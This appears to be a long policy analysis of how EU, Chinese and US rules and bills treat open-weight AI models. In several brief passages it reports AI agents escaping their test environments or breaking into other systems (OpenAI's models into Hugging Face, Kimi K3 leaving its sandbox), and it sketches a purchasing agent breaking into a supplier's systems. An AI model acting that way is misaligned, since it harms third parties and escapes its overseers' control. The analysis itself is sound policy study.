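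The rule can also miss gradual changes. If four fine-tuners working in turn each added 1.5×10²⁴ operations to the smaller model, the total would reach 1.1×10²⁵, yet none of them would have used a third of the original computation. The Commission could still intervene, because the fraction is only an indication of a significant change.

The larger gap concerns safeguards. Training away a model's refusals takes far less than a third of its original computation, so the person who does it will normally have no duties. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of small ones. For open models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, this most naturally means that the developer must assess the versions people are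 likely to make as well as the one it publishes. The Commission should state this outright.

### The Code of Practice

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out steps that providers can take to comply with Articles 53 and 55. Özcan and colleagues explain that, because open models are hard to monitor after release, the Code encourages their developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. Tse and colleagues note that providers of open models with systemic risk must still test them, simulate attacks, report serious incidents and maintain security.

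Open-source developers had to push for terms they could meet. The first draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contained requirements that open-source projects could not have met, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*. The third draft, in March 2025, made acceptable use policies optional, according to a post on the organisation's forum. These policies list forbidden uses, and a developer that had to impose one could hardly use a standard open-source licence, which permits any use.

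Mistral and Meta, the two best-known Western developers of open-weight models, responded differently to the Code. Özcan and colleagues cite a report that Mistral, the French company, had committed to it. Meta refused to sign, according to the PPC Land headline *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act and show the AI Office how it does so, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. A signatory gets a simpler way to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission may take its commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that opts out of one chapter loses these advantages for the duties in that chapter.

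### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

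The AI Office can evaluate an open model's published weights without the developer's cooperation, but it can't recall downloaded copies and may struggle to collect fines from a developer outside Europe. It therefore has the most influence between the developer's notification to the Commission and the model's release.

The EU amended the Act shortly before enforcement began. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medicine or public services, to December 2027 and August 2028. But it left Articles 53 and 55 unchanged, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* confirms that the AI Office's enforcement powers would still begin in August 2026.

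The amendment removed the Commission's power to give the Code general validity across the EU. Companies can still rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance once the Commission has judged it adequate.

The amendment also bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or material showing child sexual abuse. A developer breaks the ban if it offers a system for that purpose. It also breaks the ban if its system lacks adequate safeguards and users could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without "significant technical modification". The preamble adds that a developer's duties when misuse is reported depend partly on how it released the system, and it mentions open-source releases. How the ban applies to open image models will depend largely on whether courts count cheap fine-tuning as "significant".

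CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes another change, which affects open and closed developers differently. The AI Office now supervises most AI systems made by the company that developed the underlying model, or by another company in the same group. A business that builds a product on someone else's open model will usually answer to a national authority instead, while the AI Office oversees the model's developer.

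### What model cards leave out

A model card is the description that a developer posts with a model, usually on Hugging Face. Exempt open developers can often meet the Act's publication condition with a model card, according to Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. They examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 99.6% had a card, but only 75.2% had safety-specific information and 21.2% had an acceptable use policy.

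The cards' safety warnings were often too vague to use. A card might warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test, failure or method of attack. Many cards also didn't disclose whether the developer had trained the model on another model's outputs, so a company building on the model couldn't tell where its refusal behavior came from. Popular models were no better documented than others, which suggests that demand from users won't fix the problem. Documentation did vary by developer, with Meta and Google using many more safety-related terms than Alibaba's Qwen team.

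Counting keywords is a crude way to measure documentation. The list for chemical, biological and nuclear risks includes every word beginning with "capabilit", so a model card that mentioned only coding capabilities would count. The figure of 256 models in that category is therefore probably too high, which would strengthen the paper's conclusion. But many popular models are small and may need only a short safety section. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most-downloaded text models in mid-2025 were about 400 times larger than others.

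Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that would record:

- which other models influenced this one, and how
- how the developer trained it to behave safely, and whether people or another AI judged its answers
- what it did when testers made harmful requests directly, through role-play or over several turns
- how much effort it took to remove the safeguards
- what the developer didn't test

Anyone who altered the model would have to update or replace the card, since the original results would no longer apply. Benchmark scores would be optional. The paper also proposes a revised Apache licence with an acceptable use policy. 61.4% of the models have permissive licences that leave little room for such policies. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, for example, but the model cards don't refer to it and most of the models carry the standard Apache licence.

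The template would help a careful business choose a model and decide what to retest. Its estimate of how easily someone can remove the safeguards is especially useful. But developers would fill in the template themselves, and they have an interest in looking good. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest audits and checks by hosting platforms. They also cite evidence that compulsory disclosures often fail consumers, but reply that the template's readers would be technically skilled. That is a fair answer, though a form with dozens of boxes could still encourage developers to tick them without much thought.

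### Services and weights in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Article 2 applies them to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and excludes organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Other articles make service providers responsible for the content their services generate and require them to use lawful sources of training data.

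Özcan and colleagues note that the Measures apply to both open and closed models. The Measures focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on tests for unexpected abilities, and they contain no separate rule on publishing weights. Companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai must comply for any hosted service they offer to the Chinese public. A developer that only published weights would have a good argument that it provided no service. A business that used those weights to run a public chatbot in China would have to meet the requirements itself.

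Official guidance covers open release more fully. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. Tse and colleagues report that the committee wants model developers and open-source communities to create shared rules, tell people who download a model about its risks and their own security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. These are recommendations, so ignoring them is not in itself illegal. A list of prohibited uses would also be as hard to enforce as licence terms.

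Publishing weights and running a service thus carry very different legal duties in China. A Chinese developer that offers an open model in Europe may face a stricter duty to test it for severe risks under EU law than under the Measures, if training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer could avoid the EU duty by clearly excluding the European market. Under the guidelines, a company that built the model into a European product would then count as the provider and be responsible for a model it didn't train, probably without access to the training records.

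### Is the exemption too wide or too narrow?

One objection to the exemption is that it excuses open developers from documentation on the assumption that their releases are already transparent, while the survey of model cards shows that some disclose little. A company building on an exempt model has no right to the documentation it would get from the developer of a closed one. The exemption also removes the duty to appoint a representative in the EU, even though European authorities would struggle to reach a distant developer without one.

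Some critics worry instead about dangerous models below the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and the Commission itself calls computation an imperfect proxy for capability. Removing the open-source exemption wouldn't help, because closed models below the threshold have no testing duty either. The remedy would be a better threshold, or for the Commission to designate such models individually. But designation works poorly for an open model if it comes after release, because the testing duty then begins when the weights are already public.

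The French consultancy inno3 argues in *Open Source and AI* that the exemption is largely formal, because developers must still produce a copyright policy and a training summary. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* is more positive about the exemptions but warns that they "are not blank cheques". The remaining duties could be a real burden for a volunteer project with no legal department. But they cover what published weights don't reveal, so they are the hardest duties to justify lifting.

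The conditions on licences are easier to criticise. A developer can permit almost everything and keep the exemption, but loses it by forbidding commercial use. Chae and colleagues found that 17.8% of the models had custom licences with use policies, and some of those policies go well beyond safety. Developers with such policies may have to choose between the exemption and their restrictions. The Commission allows proportionate safety terms, which reduces this problem, but a developer can't be sure its own terms qualify until the Commission or a court has ruled on similar ones.

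Open developers may also face a duty that the exemption doesn't remove. When a company builds a high-risk system, Article 25 requires it and the supplier of the underlying model to agree in writing on what information and technical help the supplier will provide. The article excuses suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not if the tool is a general-purpose model. A developer that publishes weights for anonymous download has no practical way to sign an agreement with every company that uses them. The first of the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027, so the EU has until then to explain how the duty would apply to these developers.

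## American statutes and bills: published frameworks, audits and the power to block a release

Congress has not passed a law like the EU's AI Act. The main American laws that make developers publish how they handle severe risks are state laws, and they don't require developers to get permission before releasing a model's weights. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills that would let the federal government stop a dangerous release.

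### California, New York and Illinois

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York followed with its RAISE Act three months later. Illinois lawmakers passed a similar bill, SB 315, in 2026. It was still awaiting the governor's signature in June, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the three measures. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of a July 2026 federal bill, from Rep. Trahan's office, lists SB 315 among the state statutes.

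All three concern models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Any company that trains such a model is a frontier developer and must report critical safety incidents to the state. When it deploys a new model, it must also publish a transparency report covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any risk assessments. A large frontier developer must also write and publish a safety framework. The laws define "large" by revenue, and California's threshold is $500 million a year.

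| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Large developers must hire an outside auditor | No | No | Yes |
| Large developers must file ownership details with the state | No | Yes | Yes |

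SB 53 applies the same rules to open releases as to other deployments. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to others for use, modification or copying, so putting the weights on Hugging Face counts. The developer must publish its report by the time it uploads the weights.

A company that ignores a published framework required by law risks a fine, not just the embarrassment of breaking a voluntary promise. But the company still chooses most of the framework's contents, including how much risk it will accept. SB 53 sets no test that a model must pass, and in this respect it is much milder than SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

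### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Most of its rules for frontier models came from the state laws, but it also included many unrelated rules on subjects such as layoffs and free speech. In July they introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill on frontier models alone.

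The July text sorts developers into three tiers. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. To count as large, the company and its affiliates must also have taken in more than $50 million over the previous 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. Each tier carries the duties of those below it:

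- Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report before or at the moment of deployment, and reports critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer also publishes and follows a safety framework, registers with the Commerce Department, and pays an outside auditor each year to check that it has followed the framework.
- A very large developer also hires a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

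Most violations carry fines of up to $1 million a day.

These duties concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition applies only if the model contributes by helping someone make or release a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

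The definition partly settles an old argument about marginal risk. It excludes information that people can already get from a source other than a foundation model (a model trained on broad data for many kinds of task). A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing to another model that gives the same one, which would keep the baseline from rising with every release. But the clause on weapons counts only assistance that is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that assistance from any downloadable model is publicly available. The sponsors should close this gap, because developers releasing an open model that resembles earlier ones are the most likely to use this argument.

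### When the weights come out

The July text contains no exemption for open-weight models. It requires a new transparency report after any "substantial modification", meaning a significant deployment change that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and it lists releasing the weights as an example. A developer that first offers a model as a service and later publishes the weights would owe a report each time. Moonshot would have owed both reports for Kimi K3.1 Pro if the bill had been law in October and the model had exceeded the computation threshold.

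A second assessment makes sense at this point, because the developer is about to lose the power to filter requests and ban users. But the bill lets the developer publish the report with the weights, when outsiders can no longer change the decision to release them. Even a two-week wait, like the one Z.ai chose for GLM-5.3, would make the report far more useful.

The bill's list of critical safety incidents includes "loss of control" of a model, without defining the phrase or requiring that anyone suffer harm. Taken literally, the phrase would cover every open release. The sponsors presumably mean a model that acts against its developer's wishes, but the regulator would have to clarify this.

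### What the auditors check

Each year, an auditor checks whether a large developer followed its own framework. The framework has to meet minimum requirements that a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set. Still, a company could pass this audit with a cautious framework or a fairly permissive one.

The independent verifier of a very large developer has a harder job, because it must decide whether the company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor can establish whether a company tried to remove its own model's safeguards before releasing the weights, but auditors are not trained to judge how many useful medical tools would justify a small chance of an epidemic. Two competent verifiers could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to allow the release.

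The verifier sees unredacted records, and it reports at least every six months. The company has 14 days to explain how it will act on any recommendations, and the verifier then has a week to judge whether the company's plan is enough. The Under Secretary receives the results, but the company can decline a recommendation without breaking the law. The verifier can take a matter further only if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, which it must refer to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

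Licensed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. The immunity would not cover developers. It would probably bring more firms into a new and risky business, but it would remove one of their reasons to be careful. The government could still revoke the licence of a verifier that approved a dangerous model.

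All of this depends on an office that the Act barely establishes. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line among the definitions creates the post of Under Secretary, who then has 180 days to write the main regulations.

### Three developers that publish weights

Suppose three developers each train a model with slightly more than 10²⁶ operations and plan to publish its weights. The figures below are invented and cover 36 months.

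| | Start-up | Very large company | Foreign laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20 million | $90 billion | $600 million |
| AI spending | $300 million | $40 billion | $2 billion |
| Tier | Frontier | Very large | Large |
| Transparency report on the weight release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety framework and annual audit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent verifier | No | Yes | No |

Such a start-up is plausible. If a rented chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. The start-up's report must describe the risk assessments carried out under its framework, but a company in the lowest tier doesn't need a framework. It could therefore comply by publishing only a release date, a contact address, the languages the model supports and a few similar details.

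The very large company faces the closest scrutiny. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment because of the weight release, but the bill mentions ordering one after a substantial modification. The assessment has to come before the weights are released.

The foreign laboratory has the same duties as an American company of its size, since the bill covers any developer operating in interstate or foreign commerce. Those duties would be harder to enforce abroad. A fine of $1 million a day would have little effect on a company with no American assets, and the Commerce Department would have trouble checking the computation and spending figures that determine the laboratory's tier.

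The revenue test also favours developers that give their models away. A company could spend $12 billion on AI and still avoid independent verification if it earned less than $5 billion, and it would drop to the lowest tier if it earned $50 million or less. Lower revenue would not make its model any safer. Spending is a better measure of what a company can build and whether it can afford an audit.

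The bill is also unclear about downstream developers. A model's total includes the computation used in its original training and in any later fine-tuning. If that total decides who counts as a frontier developer, a two-person company that lightly fine-tuned a very large open model would have to produce a transparency report and incident reports. If only the company's own computation counts, it would have to produce neither, even if it had removed every safeguard. The second reading seems more natural, but the FRONTIER Act has no explicit rule to settle the question, like the EU's one-third rule.

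### Emergency orders

The July text's most powerful provision lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The provision applies to every frontier developer, including the start-up.

The Secretary can begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary must make a new finding each time to extend it. The developer can ask for a hearing, at which the government must justify the order, and can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Violations carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators can face up to ten years in prison.

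An order can apply to particular "channels of access", so the Secretary could forbid a developer from publishing weights while allowing its hosted service to continue. This would preserve many of the model's benefits.

The order is much weaker after the model is released. By default it covers fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the model, as well as later models trained largely on its outputs. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know about the order and act together with them. It would not bind someone who downloaded the weights a month earlier and works alone, even though it would cover that person's model.

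To use the FRONTIER Act's strong power to block a release, the Secretary also needs to learn of the danger in time. A very large developer's verifier might report the danger, but nothing requires the start-up to notify the government before releasing a model.

### The 10²⁶ threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which reports that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. This is awkward for both the FRONTIER Act and the state laws. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above that threshold, but it would have to publish transparency reports only for models above it. The Secretary's emergency power is also limited to those models.

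The problem is probably worse for open models. Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each weight it uses on each token of training data, and many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. A model with 3 trillion weights that uses 100 billion of them per token and trains on 50 trillion tokens needs about 3×10²⁵ operations. Its developer would have to test it for systemic risk in Europe, but it would fall below every American threshold described here.

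Open developers also tend to reach a given level of ability later than closed ones, when better methods have reduced the computation needed. If training became three times as efficient each year, an ability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1×10²⁵ two years later. The law would then cover the first closed model with that ability but not the later open one, even though only the open one is impossible to recall.

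The July text makes this hard to correct. It requires the Under Secretary to set the thresholds to capture the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, but it allows only increases. If dangerous models became cheaper to train, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the thresholds.

Thresholds based on computation do have the advantage that a developer can estimate the figure before training begins and a regulator can check it without first testing the model. One drawback of a lower threshold is that it might cover well-funded university projects, since 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million at the prices assumed above. The best fix would be to let the Under Secretary lower the threshold and designate individual models below it, as the European Commission can.

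### State laws and the revised bill

The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers over catastrophic risk in transparency, outside audits and incident reports, with no expiry date. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The June draft would instead have barred state laws on model development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that that ban could override the same three laws.

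Overriding state law is unpopular in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year halt to state AI laws from a budget bill. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed parts of the FRONTIER Act, but it objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* to the clause on state laws and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

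Developers have a reasonable case for one national rule, since a small company that publishes weights can't easily offer a different version in each state. The case is weaker where the national rule requires less than the state laws. The July bill went further than California and New York by requiring annual outside audits of large developers. But it counted a developer as large only if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI over 36 months, a condition California's law doesn't have. A company that earned $600 million a year and spent $800 million on AI over that period would need a published safety framework under California's law but not under the July bill.

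Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws. It still relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not joined it, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

### MONITOR and SAFE

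Two stronger proposals appeared in the same week as that comparison: the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican.

| | FRONTIER, July text | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Licensed verifiers, for very large developers | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
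| How the government can stop a model | Emergency order | Power to block dangerous models | Refusal of approval | Power to block, and emergency orders |
| Stronger state laws | Overridden in three areas | Kept | Kept | Kept |

MONITOR would require approval before any release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which relies on voluntary review. Approval is attractive for open weights because the government decides while its decision can still have an effect. It would also solve the FRONTIER Act's problem that the Secretary learns about a model too late.

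The main difficulty is that American approval would slow American developers most. If an American company waited four months for permission while a Chinese laboratory published a similar model, Americans could download the Chinese one. The delay would prevent little misuse, and the American company would lose customers. This supports a short deadline, after which the government must either give reasons for refusing or let the release proceed. The argument against approval is weaker for a model well ahead of all other open ones, since users would have nothing comparable to switch to.

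SAFE would have the government test models itself, both before companies used them internally and before they released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills. They highlight a provision that would let CAISI limit how quickly a company's models gain new abilities and require a specified level of human oversight of AI development.

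Government evaluators inside a company could try fine-tuning a model before release, with full access to its weights and training records. Those tests would provide better evidence than CAISI has had for any of the Chinese models it tested. But Moonshot is unlikely to let the evaluators work in its Beijing offices, and the companies most willing to publish powerful weights would remain the hardest to inspect.

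Timing is another weakness. The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most of SAFE's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Open models have trailed closed ones by about four to seven months in hacking ability. If that lag continued, any hacking ability that only closed models had when the law passed would probably be available for download well before developers had to start testing.

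Rep. Sara Jacobs's office published *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) with an outline of the bill on 19 November. In it, Jacobs called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. Maloy stressed that developers should show they have done the necessary work before a system goes into wide use. Most defenders of open release could accept that principle, but many would resist the power to block a release.

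### Would SAFE's liability rule end open release?

Critics claim that the SAFE draft would end open-weight release by making developers liable for versions that other people fine-tune. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That rule would clearly cover an incident like the one in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. It would apply less clearly to deliberate misuse, because an attacker who tells a model to break into a hospital's network intends the result.

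The difficult cases lie in between. Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model to handle its purchasing, and the model breaks into a supplier's computers to get a better price. Neither the company nor the original developer wanted this. If the law still treated the altered model as the original developer's, the developer would owe damages for harm caused by a product it had never seen.

The cost would depend on how often such harms occur. If each of the 140,000 models derived from Llama had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing $10 million in unintended damage, Meta's expected liability would be $1.4 million a year, which it could easily afford. If the chance were one in 10,000, the figure would be $140 million, and few smaller developers would risk releasing a model that might become popular.

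The critics' claim is therefore too broad, but they are right to worry about a rule that covered every fine-tuned version. Such a rule could drive out small developers while leaving the richest in business, and it would have little effect on foreign laboratories. Congress could avoid most of the damage by holding the original developer responsible for what its own tests should have revealed, including the effects of cheap and predictable fine-tuning. The company that adapted the model would be responsible for the rest. Courts already tend to divide responsibility this way.

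### Anthropic's draft and the Senate talks

In October, Politico published a leaked bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. It would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). These figures closely match the FRONTIER Act's. However, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block the release, and the risk would have to be imminent, according to Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first and the developer goes to court afterwards.

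Having a judge decide first protects developers from a careless or politically motivated order. It also takes time, which matters more with open weights because no court order can undo their release. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Neely gives Anthropic some credit for proposing a test that a court could enforce, but asks whether a company should write the first draft of its own liability test.

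Senate talks on an AI bill involving Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar looked promising in September but have since stalled. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

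A coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute opposed that last element. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by ARI (2026), the coalition urged the Senate not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones, and asked for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. The letter doesn't mention open-weight models, so it's unclear whether the coalition thinks their developers should face the same audits or stricter ones.

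The House has also moved slowly. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the July FRONTIER Act pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By early December, the revised FRONTIER Act had lost its leading Republican, MONITOR had no Republican backer, and SAFE had one but was still a discussion draft. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

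## The White House review of new models and its exemption for open ones

While Congress argued over whether the government should be able to block a release, the Trump administration began reviewing new models without a new law. The review is officially voluntary and reportedly leaves out open-weight models, even though review before release matters most for models that nobody can withdraw once they are out.

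### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had planned to sign a more ambitious draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks had concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* recounts that some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI". The signed text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules that out, as its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of a model.

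The review concerns hacking, and the order tells several agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences early.

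This sequence suits a company that releases a closed model in stages. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. A developer that publishes its weights on the first day has no trusted-partner stage. The order also provides no second review for a developer that starts with a hosted service and publishes the weights later.

Because the threshold depends only on cyber capability, a model that was dangerous only in biology would not meet it. This is a serious gap for open models, since OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss suggested that removing a model's refusals matters more in biology than in hacking.

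The government had already begun some testing before release. In May, CAISI made agreements with companies that let it evaluate models before their public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The June order added the classified threshold and gave the NSA a central role.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August, White House officials discussed it with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but did not plan to publish it, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Most of what the public knows about the framework therefore comes from people who spoke to reporters.

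| Question | The published order | Press reports about the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capability | The top American models, with open ones exempt |
| Who receives them? | The federal government, with the NSA's director deciding which models qualify | The federal government |
| When? | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | During a 30-day review |
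| What does the government test? | Cyber capabilities | Cybersecurity risks |
| How does it protect the model? | Confidentiality, security and intellectual property rules | Secure storage, detailed access logs and limits on the developer's own staff |

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports the limits on staff, citing Axios. Many proposals overlook the danger that a company may use a powerful model internally before anyone outside has examined it. The limits could reduce that danger, but they would also make the review more disruptive for the company.

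Because the framework hasn't been published, outsiders can't check what the government does when a model performs worryingly well on the hacking tests, or whether a developer can challenge the result. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework.

### A licence in practice?

The government used its power over a developer before it finished the framework. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Forlini (2026) reported in *Baffling* that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again.

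Two weeks after the Commerce Department acted, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, offered it only to a small group of partners. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release, which followed a day later. Google also gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it.

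The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to a licensing system. It concedes that no single step creates a licence, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But it argues that a company that has watched a competitor lose its products has good reason to treat a request as an order. It also worries about who gets early access. For example, a president could use a secret system to classify one political party as a trusted partner and exclude the other.

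Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order more cautiously, as voluntary in form. That description fits the order's text, but the think tank's description better fits how OpenAI behaved. No company is publicly known to have refused a review under the framework, so the consequences of refusing are uncertain.

Export controls would give the government much less power over an open model than over a closed one, because threatening the developer works only before the weights are released. The government could still make that threat under the reported exemption, because the Commerce Department's export powers do not depend on the framework.

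### How open models came to be exempt

In July, before the exemption became public, officials discussed restricting Chinese open models. According to Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, some officials suggested that they were about to impose export controls and other restrictions to retaliate for Chinese companies' alleged distillation of American models (*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, 2026). Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association led a campaign defending open models in the same month as the industry's open letter.

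MacCarthy thinks this campaign partly explains the exemption. The timing fits, but the campaign was mainly against punishing Chinese developers for copying. Someone could consider that punishment foolish and still want the government to test open models for dangerous abilities.

The best evidence for the exemption comes from three unnamed people familiar with the policy. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports them as saying that the review would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open models made by American companies. The difference has little practical effect for now, because a Chinese developer is unlikely to volunteer its unreleased model to the NSA.

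The administration has given no public reason for the exemption. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe a general effort to reduce security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses the technology race to China. They also note that open models did not yet match the best American ones. Stan (2026) points out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House's August technology strategy never mentions open weights, so it contains no formal policy of promoting them.

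It is also unclear whether a gain in capability would end the exemption. If the administration exempted open models because they were weaker, UK AISI's December finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5 is a good reason to reconsider the exemption. If it wanted to help American developers compete with Chinese ones, the same finding could be a reason to keep it. The administration should explain why it exempted open models.

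### MacCarthy's argument against the exemption

MacCarthy opposes a ban on open models but argues that their ordinary use carries foreseeable risks, as with closed models. Most of the recent incidents of AI agents acting in unintended ways involved closed models. But security researchers say that Moonshot's Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems.

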